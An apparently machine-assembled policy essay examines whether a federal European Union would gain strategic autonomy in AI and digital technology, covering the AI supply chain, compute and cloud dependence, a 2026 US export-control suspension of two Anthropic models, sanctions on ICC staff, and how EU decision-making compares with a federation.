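# Would a federal European Union gain strategic autonomy in AI and digital technology?

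## The AI supply chain and Europe's place in it

The European Union (EU) buys most of its cloud computing and its most capable AI models from American companies, and it depends on China for many critical materials. Some politicians and economists, most prominently Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, argue that Europe will gain power over these dependencies only by moving from a union of states towards a federation. In a federation, the central government taxes, borrows, conducts foreign policy and commands armed forces in its own right. Would a federal EU have strategic autonomy in AI and digital technology, meaning that it could set and carry out its own policy and no other state could block it by withholding something essential?

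Whether a federal EU would gain strategic autonomy in AI depends largely on which parts of the supply chain Europe lacks. An AI service on a phone is the last step of a long chain of production. Refiners supply materials, and machine makers build the tools that print circuits. Chipmakers use those tools to produce processors, which data centre operators install and power by the tens of thousands. Cloud companies rent out the computing power, AI developers use it to train and run models, and software firms build the models into products.

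*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity. For each element, it records where suppliers have their headquarters and where production takes place, which are often different countries. Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies but only one through production on its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through production. Neither kind of position gives a government control by itself. By this count, the United States and China hold several positions in most or all layers, while most European countries do so in only a few.

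### Materials and chipmaking machines

Most chips start as silicon wafers, and chip factories also need specialty gases, light-sensitive chemicals and small amounts of metals such as gallium and germanium. Japanese firms lead in wafers and chemicals. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets in motors and hard drives. Europe makes some wafers, mainly at the German firm Siltronic, but mines and refines only small amounts of these metals.

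The EU's dependence on China extends well beyond AI. Euronews (2026) reported that China provides 47% of the products for which the EU relies heavily on foreign suppliers. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, found in trade data going back to 2000 that China has moved away from technology-intensive inputs from advanced economies, while the EU and the United States have come to depend on certain Chinese goods.

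Chipmaking machines are Europe's strongest part of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto a wafer, and finer patterns require shorter wavelengths. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. They produce the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. ASML shipped early versions in 2010, and chipmakers needed most of the following decade to start using them in volume production.

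ASML also holds almost 90% of the world market in DUV machines, and in 2024 up to 70% of shipments of some of these products went to China, according to Euronews (2026). The AI boom has made the company's position more valuable. Dutch machinery output was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, which The Straits Times' *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (2026) attributes to ASML. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, predicts that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, and it identifies EUV lithography as the main limit on faster growth.

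ASML uses American as well as European parts in these machines. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, but the light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the US government a say over a Dutch product. The United States and the Netherlands have already restricted sales to China.

### Chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI processors, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, takes place in Taiwan for nearly all advanced AI chips, according to 何's news report on customs data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

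Europe has sizeable chipmakers, among them Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP, but they sell mainly to carmakers and industry. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that the EU imports 90% of its advanced semiconductors. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has described Europe as "quite behind" in AI, and American buyers take 80% of advanced chips, according to *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race as* (Zafar, 2026).

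China's experience gives some idea of how hard this layer is to replace. Its central government already has the powers that a European federation would acquire, and it has backed domestic chips for years. Even so, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls explain part of the gap, since they keep Chinese firms from getting the best foreign tools and memory. A European federation on good terms with Washington would not face these controls.

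### Electricity, data centres and computing capacity

Analysts usually compare regions by computing capacity, which combines chips with the buildings, grid connections and power needed to run them. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 75%, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026). *Special Compute Zones*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, gives nearly the same figures for capacity inside the EU. Draghi put the EU's share at just under 5% in a September 2026 article, according to 冯's summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心* (2026).

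China's share depends on the measure. Epoch AI's customs and production data suggest that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there, compared with 72% in the United States. Europe 2031, using Epoch's separate records of who owns the chips, estimates China's share at 11% by electricity use but only about 5% by performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. China therefore has one to two times Europe's capacity, and both are far behind the United States. The American lead is still growing. 何 reports that 78% of the computing power countries acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the United States.

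A narrower count gives a slightly smaller gap. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) measures operational capacity at the start of 2026 in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It finds about 123,000 in Europe and 1.4 million in the United States, a ratio of one to eleven, whereas the 5% and 75% shares imply one to fifteen. These totals leave out a great deal. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of some 12 million H100-equivalents in the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, finished or under construction. The ratio is therefore more useful than the totals. If every confirmed and likely project goes ahead, Europe would reach 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million, a ratio of one to six.

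The gap was smaller at the end of 2020, when the EU had roughly a quarter of American capacity, according to data used in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). Europe 2031 forecasts that the European share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to a little over 5% by 2031, even as European capacity grows tenfold, from 2 gigawatts to almost 21. Some of that capacity would be outside the EU, since the forecast also covers Norway and the United Kingdom.

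Counting computing power by location also overstates how much of it Europe controls. Draghi writes that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology giants. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share that Europeans own and could direct in a crisis must be well below 5%.

Delays hold back data centre construction in Europe more than electricity prices do. Electricity prices push costs far above Chinese levels in parts of Europe, though a data centre in Sweden costs only about a tenth more than one in China. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, calculates that a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025 and would bring in about $8,540 in rent at Amazon's list prices if used to run the newest AI chips. With margins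 that large, delay costs more than electricity. A data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany, according to Draghi's September article, mainly because permits and grid connections take longer in Germany.

Draghi's main explanation for Europe's lower investment in data centres is scattered demand. Investors want long contracts before they fund data centres, and in the United States the big cloud companies and AI developers sign them. European demand is spread over millions of firms, and even the large ones tend to buy computing power a year at a time. Draghi (2026), in *Europe Can Again Turn Crisis Into Union*, expects the United States to spend roughly five times more than Europe on data centre construction by 2030. The EU's response so far includes AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres partly funded from public budgets.

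### Cloud services

Most firms and public offices rent computing, storage and software from a cloud provider rather than buying AI chips themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of this market in Europe. European providers hold 15% of the market in Europe including the United Kingdom, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (July 2025), and 13% of the EU market, according to the Parliament's study of December 2025. On either measure, the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have around 2% each.

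European cloud providers more than tripled their revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold to €61 billion. Their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Synergy Research Group considers the gap close to unbridgeable because American cloud companies invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter. This judgement is about private firms competing on their own and doesn't cover what governments could do with public money or purchasing rules. Existing customers would still be slow to switch. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues point to long contracts and proprietary formats, which make leaving expensive even where a good alternative exists.

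### Models and applications

Mistral AI, in Paris, is the best-known European developer of large language models, but at the end of 2026 it trails the leading American and Chinese developers. Only one of the top 64 large language models is European, according to The Straits Times. An older count, from Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), had 40 American foundation models, 15 Chinese and three European. These counts don't measure quality, but analysts who look at capability agree on the order. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele place Europe significantly behind both countries at the frontier and cite a shortage of capital as the first reason. Europe attracts about 5% of the world's venture funding for AI, and the United States more than half.

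European companies including ASML, the consultancy Capgemini and the travel technology firm Amadeus have committed to buy computing capacity from Mistral over several years, which should help it finance one gigawatt before 2030. That would be about half of all the capacity Europe will have at the end of 2026, but less than 1% of the world total that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031.

A customer who loses access to an American model, as happened during a suspension in June 2026, can often switch to another within days or weeks. Mistral and several Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and run. The replacement will be weaker, so simple tasks such as summarising letters will continue much as before, but work that only the best models can do will stop.

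The European Commission, the EU's executive, seems to have accepted second place in AI models. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued in September 2026 that Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it, and should concentrate on AI in industry (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*). Europe does have more to build on in applications, with strong industrial software and decades of factory and health data. But the general-purpose software underneath is mostly American. Around 80% of European corporate spending on software and cloud goes to American vendors, Android and Apple's iOS run nearly every phone, and SAP is the only prominent European enterprise software company.

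### Dependence in the other direction

Other countries also depend on Europe. China still relies on ASML for DUV machines. ING reports that the EU was the largest foreign supplier to the United States in 2025, providing $633 billion in goods, or 19% of American imports. Sultan and Matthes, of the German Economic Institute, conclude that the United States depends on EU goods much more than people generally assume.

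Analysts often start by counting the products for which a country depends heavily on foreign suppliers, but such a count reveals little about power. The European Commission found 137 of these products for the EU in 2021, worth around 6% of the bloc's imports from outside, according to Ulgen, in *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*. A similar list of products that Americans buy mainly from Europe could count a type of cheese and an EUV machine equally. American shoppers would replace the cheese within a week, but if ASML stopped exporting its machines, no other supplier could take over for years, and the makers of the most advanced chips could not expand. Import shares also leave out what the buyer makes at home, so a country may get 90% of its imports of a chemical from the EU and still produce most of what it uses. Ulgen therefore looks beyond trade data and considers how friendly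 the supplier is.

An American cut-off of cloud software could hurt Europe within weeks, while Europe's best means of pressure, halting the supply of new EUV machines, would take months or years to work. Euronews (2026) reports a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would keep working for up to 30 days after sanctions, until the licences expired. Chipmakers could keep running the EUV machines they already have for as long as parts and servicing were available.

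The replacement times below are rough estimates for a buyer who loses the main suppliers. Only the data centre row is based on published construction times.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Europe's position | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | China for gallium and rare earths; Japan for wafers and chemicals | Makes some wafers, imports most refined metals | Weeks or months where stocks or other sellers exist; often ten years for new mines |
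| Chipmaking machines | ASML for lithography; American and Japanese firms for most other tools | Near-monopoly of EUV, with some American parts | Ten years or more for EUV |
| AI chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture), South Korean firms (memory) | Imports 90% of advanced chips | Five to ten years, possibly longer |
| Electricity and data centres | United States, about 75% of AI computing capacity; China, 5–10% | About 5%, much of it serving American firms | Two to three and a half years per site, if chips are available |
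| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 70% of the European market | 13% or 15% of its own market | Months for one organisation, years for a whole economy |
| Models | American developers, then Chinese | Mistral, behind both | Days or weeks for a weaker model; years to match the best |
| Applications | Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle, Salesforce | SAP and industrial software | Weeks for simple tools, years for core business systems |

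## What strategic autonomy means

Strategic autonomy is the ability to set and carry out policy without another state blocking it by withholding something essential. It began as a military term. According to the University of Miami's *Catch the Replay*, Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, describes it as the capabilities, capacities and control that a country needs to make its sovereignty real. Digital sovereignty applies the same idea to chips, cloud services, data, software and AI. *Navigating Dependencies, Power, and Democratic Resilience in a Changing Global Order*, a policy brief from the Commission's research centre, defines digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity to act independently in the digital realm while staying open and connected to global networks.

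Self-sufficiency, or making everything at home, is a stronger condition than autonomy and much more expensive. Timmers treats it as one of four ways to achieve autonomy, and thinks it might work for the United States and China but not for Europe. The Washington think tank CEPA estimates that separating Europe from American and Asian technology would cost €3–5 trillion. Autonomy doesn't require self-sufficiency. A country that imports all its wheat from twenty sellers can still get wheat if one of them refuses to sell.

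Europe has considerable regulatory power, but that is different from autonomy. The EU can fine an American AI company or set conditions for the products it sells in Europe, but no EU law can oblige the US government to let the company export them. Sevenard and Cook (2026) similarly distinguish between governing a technology and controlling the capabilities that make it powerful in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*.

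Bargaining power is not enough either. A large market gives the EU influence over the terms of a deal, but the other side can still refuse. When Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington in mid-2026 to sign a declaration on AI supply chains, his main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. He did not get it, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

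### Weaponised interdependence

Research on economic pressure used to focus on pairs of countries in which one needed the other's oil or grain. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks of banks, cables and suppliers. These networks tend to become more unequal as they grow. Banks join the payment system that other banks already use, and each one that joins makes the system more attractive to the next. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs, and a user gains little by leaving unless many others leave at the same time.

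SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, grew in this way. It sent its first message in 1977 and by 2016 connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted to replace slow and insecure telegrams, and had no foreign policy in mind. But a state with authority over such a hub can use it against others. It can read the information passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can observe everyone else. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

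A state can watch the traffic through a network hub, or shut other countries out of it, only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can give orders to its operators. The United States has more hubs than any other power. Even so, Farrell and Newman concluded in 2019 that on the internet it could only watch, because it had no institutions for demanding that other countries be shut out. They counted the EU among the few powers with hubs of their own, though European privacy law makes it harder for governments there to collect the data that passes through them.

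SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but Europe has not always controlled it. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks, as both the EU and the United States wanted. In November 2018 it suspended Iranian banks again, although the EU was trying to save the nuclear agreement with Iran that the United States had abandoned. SWIFT and its member banks had more to fear from the United States than from the EU. A federation could give orders to European hubs such as SWIFT through a single government, but it would also have to protect them from American penalties.

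### A test for autonomy

Farrell and Newman's account suggests three questions to ask about any service that Europe gets from abroad:

- Could an outside state stop it?
- How soon could Europe replace it?
- Could Europe impose a comparable cost in return?

Europe lacks strategic autonomy where an outside state can stop an essential service, replacing it would take longer than Europe can manage without it, and Europe cannot deter that state by threatening to retaliate. Europe can therefore depend on foreign suppliers and still be autonomous if it can replace them quickly or make a credible threat. It also matters whether Europe buys something it keeps or a service that must be supplied continuously. Processors already installed in a European data centre go on working if deliveries stop, but Europe could lose access within an hour to a model that runs on an American company's servers.

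Mügge (2026) argues in *Making digital sovereignty tractable* that any general definition or measure of digital sovereignty will fail, because the phrase covers a huge number of separate vulnerabilities. He recommends listing the concrete problems and dealing with them in order of importance. The three questions fit that advice because they are answered separately for each service and don't produce an overall grade for Europe.

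The American think tank ICLE would also consider intent, judging a foreign supplier by whether its home state is likely to turn it against Europe and whether the supplier could resist. This is a sensible guide to how much Europe should spend on protection, and few people would treat a Canadian cloud company like a Chinese one. But a government's intentions can change with one election, and replacing American cloud services across the European economy would take years.

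### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its frontier models (those among the most capable in existence). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. One model, Fable 5, was on general sale. The other, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of users. This was the first known US export control on a specific frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

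Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it would otherwise have had to establish the nationality of every user, even those who reached the models through other companies' software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard for a recall to everyone would halt nearly all new models.

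The Commission responded mildly, saying that the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Washington restored access to Americans first. In late June more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the controls.

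Some European lawmakers called this power a kill switch. Hendrix (2026) points out in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru* that the Europe 2031 scenario, published days before the order, had projected such a cut-off for 2029.

Reiners thinks the fears were overblown. He argues that the administration reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because it had no other tool, and that a government could coerce its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. He is probably right about the motive, since the order came with no known demand on Europe and also cut off ordinary American customers from Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

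But autonomy depends on what another state can do, whatever its reasons. The United States turned out to have both the hub and a legal instrument for closing it, the combination Farrell and Newman describe. The next order might also hurt Americans less. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify users who are foreign nationals and prepare to block or reroute their access. Once AI companies and their customers can sort users this way, the US government could cut off Europeans without cutting off Americans. Reiners himself reports that American controls on frontier models have tightened since June.

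The suspension did little lasting damage because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available. But most of these were also American, and an order covering every American frontier model would have left Europeans with weaker ones. Europe also could not retaliate quickly, because halting deliveries of ASML's machines would have taken months to do damage. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the EU's main legislative response to such dependence, would not have helped on 12 June, according to ICLE's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*.

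### Sanctions on International Criminal Court staff

The United States has deliberately used its position against people working in Europe. It imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whose investigations had extended to American and Israeli personnel. *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Alemanno, 2026) reports that the sanctions led these officials to lose their bank cards and online accounts, and that the Court is now replacing Microsoft Office with open-source software made in Europe.

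American companies have to obey these sanctions, and European ones often comply because they fear that the United States will penalise them too. Alemanno gives the example of Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur whom the United States sanctioned in July 2025. The Italian bank Banca Etica refused her an account. Italian law did not require the refusal, but the bank feared for its operations and its nearly 100,000 members and customers. Even a sanctioned person who finds another bank may be unable to pay by card, because in 13 of the euro area's 20 members in 2025, every card payment went through an international scheme, usually Visa or Mastercard.

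Far fewer people felt these sanctions than the suspension of Fable 5, but they show a more serious lack of autonomy. The Court can change its office software in months, but a judge cannot build a payment network, and Europe has so far found no way to make the sanctions hurt the United States. They also make Reiners's reassurance look weaker, because Washington has less self-destructive ways to apply pressure than shutting down its AI companies. When it sanctions individuals, American firms lose only a handful of customers.

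### Does Europe need its own frontier model?

The Commission's view of what strategic autonomy means has changed. When it announced the AI gigafactories in February 2025, it intended them for developing frontier models. In that September's State of the Union speech, Ursula von der Leyen called European AI “essential to Europe’s future independence”. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) contrasts that statement with the Commission's position a year later. By then Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, had argued that Europe should focus less on competing on frontier models and more on using AI in its industry (Ströbele Romero). This advice suits American suppliers, and Snabe also held a board seat at Google Cloud. He has suspended that role until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence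 Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

Ursula von der Leyen took the same position in her speech of 16 September 2026, though she still wanted European computing capacity, above all for national security. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) names health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space as the most promising sectors. Yet in *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) also promised “an independent Europe that has the power to act”. These two aims are compatible only if Europe can count on access to good models.

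There is a sound economic case for concentrating on using AI rather than developing models. A carmaker that designs better cars with AI keeps much of the benefit whoever trained the model, and it can change suppliers. A European developer might spend a fortune and still have only the third-best model.

Governments and developers can refuse the best models to those who only use them. They can also delay access rather than cut it off, as happened in June. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, which gave them a head start. Suppliers can also become competitors. *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Tech Policy Press) gives the example of Anthropic, which now competes with its customer Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds software with AI. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and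 Saari, 2026) adds that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value flows to American AI developers and cloud companies. That is mainly a loss of income, but it also leaves Europe with less money for alternatives.

How much it matters if Europe is refused a frontier model depends on what the model is for. A hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters needs only a model that does the task well enough, and it loses nothing if others have a better one. But if hackers attacking a power grid have a stronger model than the team defending it, they may find a flaw first. Europe therefore needs frontier access most in security and in industries where rivals compete on research. A European model would still depend on foreign suppliers, because it would run on Nvidia processors made in Taiwan, but if supplies were cut off it would keep running on the processors already installed.

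Several writers look for a position in between. Anu Bradford, a law professor who has written widely on the EU's regulatory influence, considers total technological sovereignty an illusion but also rejects resignation to vassalage. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (Bradford, 2026) proposes selective sovereignty instead. This leaves open which technologies to select, a choice the three questions above could help with.

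Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, recommend “AI latency”. A country has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb quickly but has not done so. With AI latency, Europe would keep enough chips, data and experienced engineers to train a strong model at short notice. This would shorten the time needed to build a replacement and cost less than a permanent race. Europe would still need far more computing capacity than it controls today, and engineers who have recently trained large models.

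Alemanno considers three routes to digital sovereignty. He rejects the first, self-sufficiency, because he thinks no bloc could achieve it. The second is to develop chokepoints of Europe's own. A Jacques Delors Institute study he cites found that China gets more than 80% of its imports of 41 products from the EU, and that the United States does so for 67 products. These counts don't show how quickly the buyers could switch suppliers. The third route is to form coalitions with partners that buy together, set standards and agree on safeguards against politically motivated cut-offs. None of this requires a European frontier model. Alemanno believes that Europe already has considerable power but that its national leaders struggle to use it together, which is close to the federalists' diagnosis.

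### Downloadable Chinese models

Europe might avoid the whole problem by using models that Chinese companies give away. DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own data. Reiners considers these models comparable to American ones in performance and much cheaper to run. That is fair for everyday work, but the best American models remain some months ahead.

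Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of an AI model that is already on a European server. This is an inexpensive safeguard for letter writing, translation and much ordinary programming.

The safeguard weakens over time. Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing new models, and after a year or two Europeans would be working with an outdated one. According to the Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty*, China offers free models now so that developers abroad will depend on its technology later. Users also cannot check how a model behaves in every situation, which rules out foreign models for some military and intelligence work.

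Europe would also need somewhere to run the models. Large ones require expensive servers, and if millions of users switched at once, they would compete for Europe's small computing capacity, much of which American firms own or rent. Open models would therefore be most useful if Europe had its own data centres, and if governments and companies had tested the switch before they needed it.

### An objection to the aim

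Aline Blankertz of the SINE Foundation, a German non-profit, doubts that Europe should pursue this kind of sovereignty. Blankertz (2026) argues in *Digitale Souveränität* that the EU's plans copy Donald Trump's logic that the strongest make the rules, and that they deepen Europe's dependence. She notes that the slogan of sovereignty appeals to the far right and to Nvidia and Microsoft, which use it to sell more chips and data centres in Europe. She prefers collective self-determination, with digital technology that serves the common good.

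The gigafactories illustrate her point about dependence. If Europe fills them with Nvidia processors, it will control more computing capacity but also pay more to an American supplier. That could still be an improvement by the three questions, because the processors would keep working during a cut-off. The spending would be poor value if an American cloud company also ran the gigafactories.

The moral objection is harder to answer, because the third question in the test is whether Europe could hurt others in return. A Europe that can halt the world's supply of advanced chipmaking machines could use that power to protect a court in The Hague, or to extract concessions from a poorer country that has done it no harm. Europe could misuse this capacity and still meet the definition of strategic autonomy. But it would need some of the same capacity to carry out Blankertz's own programme, since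 the United States could otherwise obstruct the programme with sanctions or export controls.

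## What a single political unit means and the argument for one

How much a federation would change depends on the policy. A majority of EU governments can already bind the rest on tariffs or product safety, but one government can stop the other 26 from imposing sanctions or creating a new EU tax.

### How the EU decides

The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces them, and its members may not take instructions from any government. The Council and the European Parliament amend and adopt the laws together. Each member state has one minister in the Council, and citizens elect the Parliament every five years. The Court of Justice, with one judge from each state, interprets the laws. Presidents and prime ministers meet separately in the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction but passes no laws.

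The EU may act only in policy areas where its member states have given it the legal power to do so, called a competence. They granted these competences in two treaties, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), or TEU, and the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU. On the European Commission's list, the EU alone legislates on customs, competition in the single market, most trade and the euro area's monetary policy. It shares power over the single market, energy, research and transport with the member states. In industry, education and culture it can only support what they do, and national security remains entirely their responsibility. AI falls under several of these headings. A law on the safety of AI products belongs to the single market, while the use of a model by spies or soldiers is a national matter.

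The Council of the EU usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing 65% of the population. At least four states must oppose a law to block it. About 80% of EU laws pass this way, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. The Council's *Unanimity* lists the main exceptions, including most foreign policy, common rules on indirect taxes, and the EU's revenue and long-term budget.

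Even in foreign policy, Article 31 of the TEU offers some ways around a veto. A government can abstain and declare that it will not apply a decision, while accepting that it commits the EU. Ministers can use a qualified majority to implement a policy that all governments have already agreed. The European Council can also extend majority voting to new subjects, though never to defence, and only if every leader consents. In September 2026, 11 governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to explore wider use of majority voting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. Their countries have more than 60% of the EU's population, but any formal extension would also need the agreement of the other 16 governments.

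### Confederation, federation and unitary state

In a unitary state such as France, the central government can redraw or abolish the levels of government below it. In a federation such as Germany or the United States, the constitution guarantees powers to both the central government and the states, and the central government has its own taxes and armed forces. In a confederation, the member states keep the final say, usually through vetoes, and the central government depends on them for money and armed forces.

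The United States began as a confederation. From 1781 to 1789 its Congress could declare war and conduct diplomacy but could not levy taxes or regulate trade between the states. The EU has almost the opposite powers. It regulates trade between its members in great detail but has no army.

The EU therefore fits none of the three categories. As in a federation, its law overrides national law, and citizens can rely on it in national courts. Chatham House's *Draghi wants real decision-making power in Europe, not a federal Big Bang* (2026) describes the European Central Bank as a federal body in all but name. But the EU's members control nearly all taxes and all the armed forces, and they may leave, as the United Kingdom did. Jacques Delors, who led the Commission from 1985 to 1995, called the EU an "unidentified political object" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021) and also a federation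 of nation states. Chatham House argues that vagueness about what the EU is has helped integration, because federalist language is taboo in France and the far right rejects it everywhere.

### Stronger than Washington on internal trade

The EU has more authority over France's rules on internal trade than the US government has over Texas's. *Why Did Europe's Single Market Surpass America's?* (Parsons, Matthijs and Springer, 2021) compares the two systems area by area. In the EU, a national rule that merely makes cross-border business less attractive is unlawful unless it treats locals and outsiders alike, serves an important public interest, is suitable for that purpose and goes no further than necessary. American courts mostly strike down only state laws that deliberately discriminate against outsiders, and they let states favour local firms with subsidies and public contracts. Public purchasing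 rules in 47 states contain such preferences.

*Polanyian Means to Hayekian Ends?* (Matthijs and Parsons, 2022) found that Canada and Australia give their central governments even less authority of this kind. In 2018 Canada's Supreme Court let New Brunswick keep its limits on beer from other provinces because their primary purpose was not to protect local sellers. Germany is harder to compare because its federal parliament passes most economic regulation itself, so its states have few rules that could conflict.

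Moving for work can be easier between EU countries than between US states. A hairdresser who moves from Lisbon to Amsterdam can apply online for a Dutch licence. One who moves from Ohio to Pennsylvania faces 2,100 hours of training and two exams, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *European Lessons for American Economic Renewal*.

This finding concerns rules, and Americans still trade and move across state lines far more than Europeans do across national borders. Trade between states equals about 40% of GDP in the United States and 20% in the EU. Jacobs and Parsons's *The Comparative Federalism of Single Markets in Europe and the United States* (2025) confirms that the EU has the stricter rules and the less integrated economy. A shared language probably helps an American firm more than any court ruling does. The EU may also be becoming slightly less strict, as TaxProf Blog's *Regulatory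 Mismatches in the United States and the European Union* (2025) notes a recent trend towards leaving more to the member states.

The EU can have broad authority over markets without large taxes, an army or a single foreign policy because rules cost little to make. The Commission needs lawyers and inspectors, and its staff is about the size of a city government's. Companies and national administrations bear most of the cost of compliance, and national courts apply EU law alongside national law.

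The EU's share of public spending, however, is far smaller than a federal government's. Matthijs and Parsons (2023) calculated in *Muscles from Brussels* that the EU accounted for about 3% of the combined public spending of the EU and its members in 2021. The central government's share was 43% in Canada, 52% in the United States and 60% in Germany. The EU also owed only 0.7% of Europe's public debt, though its borrowing for pandemic recovery has since raised that share. Yet it reviews the national budgets of euro countries and can fine governments that overspend, which the US federal government cannot do to an American state.

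Parsons and colleagues attribute Europe's strong market rules to the Commission and the Court, which had an explicit mandate to remove barriers, and to the European supporters of free markets who backed them. In the United States, similar people sided with defenders of states' rights. Parsons and colleagues reject the explanation that Europe needed such rules more, since governments often fail to create what a region needs. This history offers federalists only limited encouragement. Judges could extend the EU's power over markets one case at a time, but courts cannot create a European army. Member states would have to hand over their forces and taxing powers openly.

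### What a full federation would change

People mean different things by a federal Europe, so this section uses one definition. Suppose the 27 members formed a state whose government levied its own taxes and issued its own debt. Its parliament and a chamber of states would decide by majority. It would have one foreign policy, one defence policy with federal armed forces, and one intelligence service. A single authority would grant export licences and screen foreign investment. The member states would keep everything else, including schools, hospitals, local policing and their own taxes.

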